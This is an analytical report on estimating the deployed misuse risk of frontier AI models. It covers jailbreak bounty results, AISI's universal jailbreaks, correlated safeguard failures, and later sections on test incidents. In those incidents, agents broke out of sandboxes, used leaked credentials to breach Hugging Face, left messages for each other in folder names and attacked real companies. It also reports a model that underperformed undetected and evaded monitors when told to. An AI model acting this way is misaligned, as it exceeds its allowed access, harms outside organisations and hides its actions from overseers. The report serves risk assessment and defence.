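A trial with volunteers can also fall short of the worst case. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. A committed attacker might learn to use the models better, or work for longer than eight weeks. Four new frontier models also came out during the trial. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on the same problems. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what a novice could do with the models on sale in late 2026.

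A company should use human trials to estimate deployed risk, because they bear directly on h, the probability of harm once someone has the capability. It should not use them to shrink the margin on its capability tests. That margin covers what the model might do under better elicitation, and a volunteer's trouble with a pipette is little evidence of that. Human trials are also irrelevant to attacks that a model can carry out by itself, as many of AISI's hacking tests require. If, instead of using human trials, a company assumes that every novice will get the full benefit of the highest score, it adds a second, unstated margin.

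Better trials would make h less of a guess. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a leading biology benchmark, but it took a team of four more than a year. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and using cheaper automated tests for the models released in between. A company could then tighten its safeguards if a trial showed they were too weak. METR limits the proposal to releases that a company can reverse, which excludes published weights, and to cases where a few months of higher risk would be tolerable.

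## How much credit safeguards can be given

An estimate of deployed risk is only as accurate as its estimate of f, the probability that the safeguards fail to stop an attempt at misuse. If a company believes its filters stop 199 attempts in 200 but they stop only 9 in 10, it underestimates the risk by a factor of 20. Most of the evidence about f comes from people whom the company pays or invites to attack its system.

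### What a clean test can show

The 3/n limit used earlier comes from a short calculation. If the true bypass rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5 percent of the time is the solution of:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit rises to about 4.7/n if one attempt succeeds and about 6.3/n if two do.

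The bound holds only if attempts are independent and real attackers resemble the testers. Red-teaming rarely meets either condition. The tests of Anthropic's filters illustrate this well because the company has published the counts.

### The bounties on Anthropic's filters

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate AI models that read a conversation and block it if it breaks written rules about weapons. According to Anthropic, the first generation cut the jailbreak success rate from 86 percent on an unguarded model to 4.4 percent. But an attacker can try many times, so the company also looked for universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most of the dangerous requests in a field.

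Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. Participants knew how the system was built and had to get detailed answers to ten questions about weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that they spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so even the amount of testing is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

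Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested four later versions with eight questions each. An answer counted as harmful if it had at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards. An attack that got harmful answers to more than five questions was a "high-risk vulnerability". In the table below, a universal jailbreak is an attack that got them to all eight. The last column adds the 95 percent upper limit that the counts imply if every query was independent.

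| Version | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Upper limit on vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 3.0 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 2.8 |
| A cheap filter, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 1.8 |
| A probe of the model's activations, then a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 2.4 |

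The last version, which Anthropic built for production, had the lowest rate of discovered vulnerabilities. The evidence that it is more robust than the first version is weaker than it looks from the counts. If its rate of vulnerabilities were the same as the first version's, testers would still have had about a 12 percent chance of finding at most one in 198,000 queries.

The choice of what to count as one attempt matters more. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production version in 198,000 queries, which gives an upper limit of 3/198,000, or about 1 in 66,000 per query. But that treats the queries as independent, and they are far from it. Cunningham and colleagues put the total effort at 1,736 hours, or about 43 working weeks. If each week counts as one independent attempt, the upper limit is about 7 percent a week, and an attacker who kept trying for ten weeks could have as much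 as an even chance of success. A risk estimate depends on the chance that an attacker eventually gets through, so the weekly figure is closer to what a company should use.

The bound also fails against better attackers. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the third version in 569,000 queries. Expert red-teamers outside the programme then found several, although they needed automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

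Evidence on Anthropic's newer models is thinner. Value The Markets' *Anthropic Addresses Jailbreak Claims Against Claude Fable 5 AI Model* reports that more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing before Fable 5's launch in June 2026 found no universal jailbreak. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five AI judges confirmed it. The models resisted most attacks, but some succeeded.

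### What counts as a failure

Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports. The value of f depends on what counts as a jailbreak, so a company that counts only universal jailbreaks will report a much lower rate than one that counts every forbidden answer.

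Anthropic has since proposed a scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, with each level several times worse than the one below. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. Reviewers can raise the score but not lower it. A common scale would let a company state f separately for each level, though a jailbreak's score can fall as other tools improve. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that reveals a famous software flaw would have been serious in 2021 but scores 0 today, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

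Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two on Claude Opus 4, and its accuracy on PhD-level science questions fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one and to 32 percent with the other. An attacker who gets past the filters may therefore get less capable help than the evaluators' tests suggest. Giving safeguards much credit for this would be unwise, because the loss varies widely between jailbreaks and attackers can look for one that reduces accuracy less.

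Safeguards can fail without a jailbreak, because the developer and outside experts disagree about which requests are dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 percent is not an estimate of f, because the answers Astra gave to those requests vary in how dangerous they are. The added protection also reduced the share of harmless requests that got through from 99 to 95.3 percent.

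Anthropic similarly sets its cyber filters to deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this extra blocking a "safety margin", and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. This is the kind of safeguard margin that the companies' frameworks lack, but Anthropic does not express it as a number that could be used in a risk estimate.

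### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

AISI has the strongest record of breaking safeguards. By December 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. It measures robustness by how long its experts take to break the safeguards. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time needed to get help with biological weapons rose from 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness to more than seven hours using a new one.

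The strength of safeguards varies by type of misuse and by model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of AISI's team, described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A single value of f would hide these differences, so a company needs a separate value for each threat path.

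In 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI changed the safeguards, but according to The Decoder, AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. AISI then found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar methods.

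AISI's testers have advantages that criminals lack. For earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, its internal policies and the written reasoning of its safety monitors, and switched off some protections so they could attack others one at a time. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours. But a small team with a deadline cannot match the number of people who try after release, and only one of them has to succeed and share the method.

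OpenAI tested Astra with automated attacks that used at least 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. The attacks had access to the model's private reasoning and found new jailbreaks that got it to help develop exploits. OpenAI then added protections against them. Four outside companies with less access found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. A company that had only the outside result could have wrongly concluded that the safeguards were sound.

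These hours don't apply to published or stolen weights, though removing dangerous material from the training data might still help in those cases. In October 2026 AISI found that this worked for AI models of proteins, but that the effect might not last if someone trained the model further.

### When layers fail together

Developers answer such results by pointing out that they use several safeguards. If a model's refusals fail against 1 percent of attacks and its filters also fail against 1 percent, the two together should fail against only 0.01 percent:

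0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

This calculation assumes that the failures are independent. Suppose instead that a tenth of each layer's 1 percent failure rate comes from a cause that defeats both layers, such as a topic that the company's rules do not cover. That shared cause lets through 0.1 percent of attacks. The remaining failures, 0.9 percent for each layer, coincide in another 0.008 percent. The total is about 0.11 percent, roughly eleven times the independent figure. A third layer with the same weakness would barely reduce the total.

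Two filters in sequence can catch fewer attacks than either would alone if the second checks only what the first flags. In the production version of Anthropic's filters, a probe that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only about 5.5 percent to a filter that uses more. OpenAI's misuse monitor also has a fast first stage that selects what goes to the second. If each stage independently misses 1 percent of attacks, the pair misses about 2 percent, so developers should not multiply the two miss rates. They use this arrangement because it saves money and avoids blocking innocent users, and they can set the first stage to flag almost anything suspicious so that it misses fewer attacks.

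Developers can make shared failures less common. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues tested whether different kinds of filter make different mistakes, using about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used in training. A probe that reads the model's activations and a filter that reads the text agreed less than two text filters did. Averaging the scores of the probe and the text filter stopped more attacks than using either alone. This is good evidence that variety helps, but the red-teamers were attacking older defences, and a new attacker would look for something that fools both.

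A single jailbreak can defeat both the filter and account bans, even though bans seem to be a different sort of layer because they depend on a user's behaviour over time. Looking for a jailbreak usually involves many failed attempts, which monitors can detect. But a user who buys a finished jailbreak makes few failed attempts, and if it also gets past the monitor, nothing flags the account.

### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

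*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer could argue that safeguards deserve some credit, even though AISI's record might suggest that f is 1 for any determined expert. The paper's hypothetical developer wants to show that an AI assistant with dangerous capabilities will not add more than a stated amount of expected harm, T, in a year.

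The argument first requires experts to establish that the assistant could exceed T only by helping novices along one particular route to a weapon. A novice here has less than $30,000 and little relevant experience, and a serious attempt takes more than two weeks. The experts then write a set of requests that a novice would need answered.

Next, a red team tries to get those answers from the protected assistant. The developer records how many of each tester's requests the assistant has fulfilled after each hour of work, and compares every answer with one from the unprotected model. It measures the effect of bans separately, because constantly locking testers out would leave them little time to look for jailbreaks. When a tester would have lost an account, the developer instead adds to their total the hours it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, which a second team works out.

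The developer puts these times into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. It treats safeguards as a delay. The expected harm per year is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) w(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after t days of work, and w(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work. If an attacker can make Q requests a day and needs E(r) days to get past the safeguards for r requests, then:

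p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

With safeguards, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. Suppose that obtaining and using 300 answers from an unprotected model takes 60 days and gives a 20 percent chance of success. If evading the safeguards adds 90 days, the attacker needs 150 days. If 40 percent of attackers would persist for 60 days but only 10 percent for 150, and everyone who stops early fails, the average chance of success falls from 8 percent to 2 percent. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant and compares the rest with T.

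In the model, a universal jailbreak that took seven hours to find and then kept working would add less than a day to the 60 days, so the safeguards would be given almost no credit. They would be given more only if the developer kept finding and blocking jailbreaks, or if novices were much slower than AISI's experts.

The safety case therefore covers what happens after release. The red team keeps working and searches the internet and black markets for jailbreaks that others have found. If the forecast approaches T, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. To see whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes every safeguard useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed T, because new attackers needed time to finish their projects. The simulation assumes that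 the jailbreak does not attract additional attackers.

This delay is the argument's best feature, and it suits biology, where OpenAI likewise expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help and so worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer. But the argument does not suit attacks that someone could complete in days. Clymer and colleagues leave those for future work, so their safety case gives little support to a model like Astra, which built a working attack on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

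Two of its supporting claims also look weaker now than in May 2025. The first is that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Part of the evidence was that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing, but Astra has since underperformed undetected when OpenAI told it to. The rest of the evidence has weakened less, because a misaligned model has no obvious reason to help a novice build a weapon. The second claim is that the safeguards will stay in place. The hypothetical developer argues that outsiders are unlikely to be able to remove them, but Anthropic's biological filters had an eleven-month gap that arose without any outsider's involvement.

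Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can make them all conservative. That seems right for the delay, which a red team can measure. It is harder to be conservative about the number of attempts or how long terrorists will persist, because hardly any data exist.

### Records of misuse

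Monitoring after release is the only direct source of data on real attackers. It is most informative about cybercrime, where incidents are frequent. A developer that detects 500 cases of misuse in one year and 1,000 in the next can be sure the increase is not due to chance, and can examine which safeguards the attackers got past.

Such data can reveal how real attackers work, which no red-team exercise can establish. Anthropic's first year of threat reports provides examples. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that use of Anthropic's models to improve phishing messages fell by 8.6 percent, which suggests that attackers had moved on to more useful tasks. It also notes that a state-sponsored group turned Anthropic's coding tool into an autonomous attack platform. The professional association ISACA describes a Chinese-backed group that used Claude for 80 to 90 percent of each operation, with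 people stepping in at only four to six points.

However, the records include only the misuse that a company detects. A fall in recorded misuse may mean that fewer people are attempting it or that more are escaping notice, and these have opposite implications for f. Mishcon de Reya also points out that a developer sees only its own models, so its data probably understate what the most capable attackers do, since they can choose a less monitored product.

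Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026) reported that open-weight models were approaching the cyber abilities of the leading closed models and that underground markets were selling jailbroken models. Researchers told Axios that restricted access, high costs and little incentive to change tactics had kept cybercriminals from adopting AI, but that these barriers were starting to fall. Hackers were also growing more comfortable using AI in their existing work.

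AISI estimated in 2026 that the best open models trailed closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. A developer's safeguards can keep its models' newest capabilities from criminals for about that long. The delay is valuable because defenders can use it to repair their systems, but a company should not count an attack as prevented if the attacker has moved to an open model.

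The records provide almost no evidence about rare disasters. The earlier example set a limit of 0.1 attacks on critical infrastructure a year. A company exactly at that limit would have a 90 percent chance of a year without an attack, and a company at five times the limit would still have a 61 percent chance. By the 3/n rule, it would take 30 years without an attack to show that the rate was below 0.1, and no model or set of safeguards stays in use that long.

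Near misses can provide some of the missing evidence. If monitors stop people who have made real progress towards a weapon, the developer learns something about N and about which layer worked. It still cannot infer f without knowing how many others got through. The developer can estimate this by having testers attack the live service without warning the monitoring staff, then counting how many the staff catch.

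### Whether capability weakens safeguards

Engineers set partial factors on the assumption that load and strength are independent. If more capable models were also harder to protect, f and h would rise together, and margins chosen separately for each would be too small.

The evidence so far does not show a general rule linking a model's capability to how well it resists attack. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in models' resistance, and Davies says the slight trend favoured the more capable ones. AISI attributes most of the improvement in safeguards to the money and effort that developers spend on them. OpenAI's results for the GPT-6 family are consistent with this. On cyber jailbreak tests with the outer safeguards removed, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol 79.8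 percent and the smallest model, GPT-6 Luna, 87.5 percent. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent, but OpenAI had built the tests from prompts designed to beat its earlier models, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement.

Greater capability can still weaken safeguards in at least two ways. First, a model may understand a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it does not, and AISI warns that an attacker could then communicate with the model without the monitor understanding. Second, a more capable model may hide more from its monitors. Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor, but it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. Its safeguards against misuse improved while one of the safeguards against its own misbehaviour got worse, so whether safeguards weaken as capability rises depends on the threat path.

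Capable models also help people attack safeguards. OpenAI uses one, GPT-Red, to find weaknesses in its own products, and criminals can use open models to find such weaknesses too.

A company therefore needs to measure f again for each new model, even if it keeps the same filters. Filters that read a model's activations have to be retrained whenever the model changes, so they need a new measurement in any case. In the earlier worked example, the improved filters let through 0.5 percent of test attempts, and the release passed at 0.05 attacks a year against a limit of 0.1. Suppose a successor doubles an attacker's chance of success from 1 to 2 percent, and its new abilities also raise the share of test attempts that get past the old filters to 1 percent. A company that updated only the capability figure would calculate 0.1 attacks a year and release the model. The correct figure is 200 × (5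 × 0.01) × 0.02, or 0.2, which is twice the limit.

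## Which configuration counts as deployed

Every estimate of f describes one configuration of a model, and a developer usually runs several at once. Customers get a version with filters, monitoring and a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer). But to check capability, testers must run a version with most of these switched off, often thousands of times and with powerful tools. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed five incidents in which models under test broke into the systems of outside organisations.

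### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the models could install software through an internal service called Artifactory. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used them to reach the internet. The agents also left messages for one another in Artifactory's folder names.

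The agents were looking for the answers to their tasks and guessed that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. One agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login details exposed online. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents then ran code on 41 of the platform's production dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this (OpenAI, 2026). A threshold that applied only to public releases would not have covered that model. It would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, but only in its public configuration. OpenAI later built a test of a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software.

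That ratio probably doesn't hold for all kinds of work, because ExploitGym's tasks are unusually hard and invite attacks. If it did, unprotected internal use equal to 1 percent of public use would carry as much of this risk as all public use. Either way, a developer cannot use results from its public product as evidence that its internal use is safe.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes this to the company's focus on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the highest risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. If so, the protection around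 a capability test depended on a guess about the capability the test was meant to measure.

OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But staff had earlier warnings. One team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, and on 27 June the staff who investigated a security alert advised that the test did not need to stop. A risk estimate should count monitoring as a safeguard only if people act on the alerts.

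### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and identifies three incidents involving six runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in runs that the first search had missed.

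All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner, Irregular. Claude was told in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In at least the first three incidents, the models had their safety training but lacked the filters and monitoring that protect Anthropic's public products.

| Model | What it did | Why a release-only threshold would miss it |
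|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | It was an early checkpoint, not the version that Anthropic released |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, in four separate runs | The test was part of the checks before release |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public store of Python software, which 15 systems installed | The test was part of the checks before release |
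| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It was a model for internal research |

A limit that takes effect on release day comes too late for the Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 cases, because the developer uses these tests to help decide whether to release a model. In the Opus 4.6 case, the problem is instead that an assessment of the finished model provides little information about a version from earlier in training, which may behave worse.

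The company's boundary can't settle which configurations count as deployed either, since Irregular had built the environments. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for its own tests, during which the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Some customers also use a configuration close to the one in these tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that partners with access to Mythos 5 use it without cyber safeguards, and that Anthropic is writing safety practices for them.

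Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those runs actually had an open connection, so this rate is not the chance of an attack when the connection is open. But it helps explain how a rare failure can happen several times in a few months. A public product might have more users, but a testing programme can run an unprotected model thousands of times on tasks that reward persistence.

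On 30 July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, but by 9 September it had changed its mind. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had originally stopped by itself once it identified its target as real, but it continued in most reruns.

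The difference between the two explanations matters for a threshold because a developer can fix a badly configured network in one place, whereas recklessness in the model carries over to every configuration that uses its weights. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

Adding the public safeguards to the tests would have stopped most of these incidents. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's cyber filters would have blocked the three it studied in depth. New monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, though, because the reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated.

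### Counting internal use

Evaluators have to turn off the cyber filters to measure how well a model can hack, but they can contain it in ways that still let it attack the intended target. Anthropic now asks its partners to run cyber tests in a sandbox with no internet access by default and to verify this before every evaluation. The prompt should state which systems the model may attack, and a live monitor should end the run if the model attacks any others.

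Internal use also needs its own assessment. Before OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra widely available inside the company as a coding agent, it required the model to pass an alignment evaluation and then restricted its use for an initial period. It based the monitoring for outside customers on the system it used internally. So internal use can serve as a first, smaller deployment if the company safeguards it as it would any other deployment.

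OpenAI's 2025 framework covers significant agents that the company deploys only internally, and it requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity. But readers can easily take "deployment" to exclude tests, and OpenAI's monitoring did not cover the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident.

A safer definition would count a model as deployed whenever it can act on real systems or could reach them if containment failed. The developer would list these configurations, estimate the risk of each and compare the total with its limit. If the limit covered only public use, the developer could meet it while moving its riskiest work to internal use.

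### GPT-6 Astra, from first doubt to release

OpenAI had to make several of these judgements within a month. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity. A model is rated Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

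OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also began monitoring all the model's work as an agent, including in training and tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, and that the company had informed the White House.

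By 18 August OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. It described a new monitoring system in which detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. After the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that nothing is wrong, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. OpenAI said the system uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as running the models it monitors.

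OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later. The standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. At first, only a group of testers could use the strongest cyber functions.

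### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

Astra was the first test of OpenAI's 2025 rule on halting development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the rule as a commitment to pause, but some training and testing of Astra continued because it met the new controls.

OpenAI can argue that this was consistent with the rule. On 7 August it had not ruled out a Critical rating, but it did not confirm the rating until more than three weeks later. A list of controls written on the first day might also be enough to end the halt. By the time OpenAI confirmed the rating, much of the work on those controls was done.

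That defence shows how little the rule requires. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it rated Astra under the 2025 version. Its 1 September announcement comes closest to a Critical standard. It requires safeguards that robustly prevent malicious use and rapidly detect and contain misaligned actions, but gives no measurable pass mark for either. ailabwatch had pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* took the Critical level to mean that a company should stop training the model and ideally go back to an earlier version, which is far stricter than what OpenAI did.

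### What each judgement decided

The capability threshold drove the decisions of 7 August. Test results and expert assessments led OpenAI to tighten security, monitor Astra more widely and pause work that did not comply. It acted 25 days before it confirmed the rating, which is how a cautious trigger is supposed to work.

The cause of the two-week training pause is less clear. On 18 August OpenAI attributed its slower pace to both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities, but on 1 September it described the pause as a response to the incident. According to Fortune, it also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In 杨's report *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributes the slowdown to accumulated research findings that showed varying degrees of misalignment, and Pachocki says some of the protections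 go beyond the framework.

OpenAI seems to have based the pause mostly on residual risk in its own research environment. The pause applied to several models, and OpenAI used the time to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It based the decision to restart the largest run on residual risk too, going ahead once new security requirements were in place even though Astra's capability had not fallen.

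The release also depended on residual risk. In the same announcement that confirmed the Critical rating, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough. It believed the protections on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and it had strengthened them since. It also built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56 percent of tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI later added a caution to Astra's system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

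Another reason OpenAI released the model was that defenders need such tools to find flaws before attackers do. OpenAI restricted the strongest functions as a compromise between this benefit and the risk, which divided Astra into configurations with different risks. The published capability results came from the version with Daybreak Blue access, so they describe what trusted users can do. OpenAI relies on refusals and filters to prevent everyone else from using that ability.

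Critics doubted that caution would last. Before the release, The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* warned that commercial pressure would be the real test, and that repeated containment failures were more serious with a model this capable. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Astra came out just 27 days after OpenAI announced its doubts, but the speed alone doesn't prove that the safeguards were weak.

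A better objection is that much of OpenAI's case for Astra rests on monitors that read its reasoning, which OpenAI acknowledges is harder to monitor than Sol's. "Opaque recurrence" is a design that makes reasoning harder to read, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called it possibly the worst development for AI safety so far, according to ZURB's *OpenAI shipped GPT-6 Astra then locked out paying users*. A METR review published in October found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood in July.

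### Published and stolen weights

Safeguards that run on the developer's computers do not protect copies of the weights, so f is close to 1 once the developer publishes the weights. People then use nearly the same configuration that evaluators test with safeguards off, so a limit on capability and a limit on deployed risk become almost the same check.

Test results can still differ from what users could do with the model, because evaluators and users have different resources. Evaluators may use better tools and more computation than most people who download a model, so the test can overstate what a typical user could do. But a skilled group could fine-tune the model on data the developer never had and get more out of it than the evaluators did.

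A developer also cannot withdraw published weights. Suppose a model adds 0.01 expected attacks in its first year, and better tools double that figure every year. A company that hosts the model can restrict it after the first year. If it has published the weights, the total over five years is:

0.01 + 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.31

This is 31 times the first year's risk. The risk might instead fall as defenders repair their systems and attackers move to newer models. But the developer could do little if the pessimistic forecast proved right, so the margin on capability has to cover the whole time the copies remain useful.

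Weight theft gives fewer people access to the same configuration, though the thieves may be more skilled than the average downloader. They could also steal a model that will never become a product, like OpenAI's research model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted that model after the Hugging Face incident, and it also encrypts Astra's saved versions.

Models may themselves become a means of stealing weights. On 19 July the agents in OpenAI's tests gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, which is the kind of access that could help a model copy weights, including its own. Anthropic now plans for its own models trying to hack their way out, as well as for human thieves. During a security campaign that began in April, it reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and moved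 about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

### Changes after release

A hosted model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights. Within four weeks, Astra became the basis for a new kind of product, always-on agents called "dots", and OpenAI added an appendix about them to the system card on 29 September. An agent that works all day has more opportunities to do something unauthorised than one that answers a question and stops, and its owner is probably not watching most of the time.

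OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment after significant changes in deployment. What the developer should measure again depends on the change:

| Change | What the developer should measure again |
|---|---|
| New tools or better supporting software | Capability, and which systems the model can now reach |
| Fine-tuning access | How well refusals and filters hold up on versions that customers have trained |
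| Wider permissions or longer unsupervised work | Misaligned behaviour, and how much damage the model could do before someone stops it |
| Access for more people | The likely number of attempts at misuse, and the quality of vetting |
| Looser filters | The share of attacks that get through |
| Published weights | Capability after fine-tuning, with no credit for hosted safeguards |

Loosening a filter could let more attacks through, so a developer should repeat its red-team tests before each such change rather than treat it as routine maintenance. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and it plans to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It has good reason to, because the monitors sometimes stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

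Extending trusted access has a similar effect. Suppose one vetted user in 10,000 is malicious or loses control of an account. With 200 users, the developer should expect 0.02 such cases, but with 50,000 it should expect five. Vetting that was adequate for 200 users may be too weak for 50,000, even though they all use the same version of the model.

Small changes can also add up even if no single one seems to justify a new assessment, just as successive releases can under a limit on marginal risk. A developer can guard against this by comparing each new configuration with the last one it assessed in full, rather than with the previous version.
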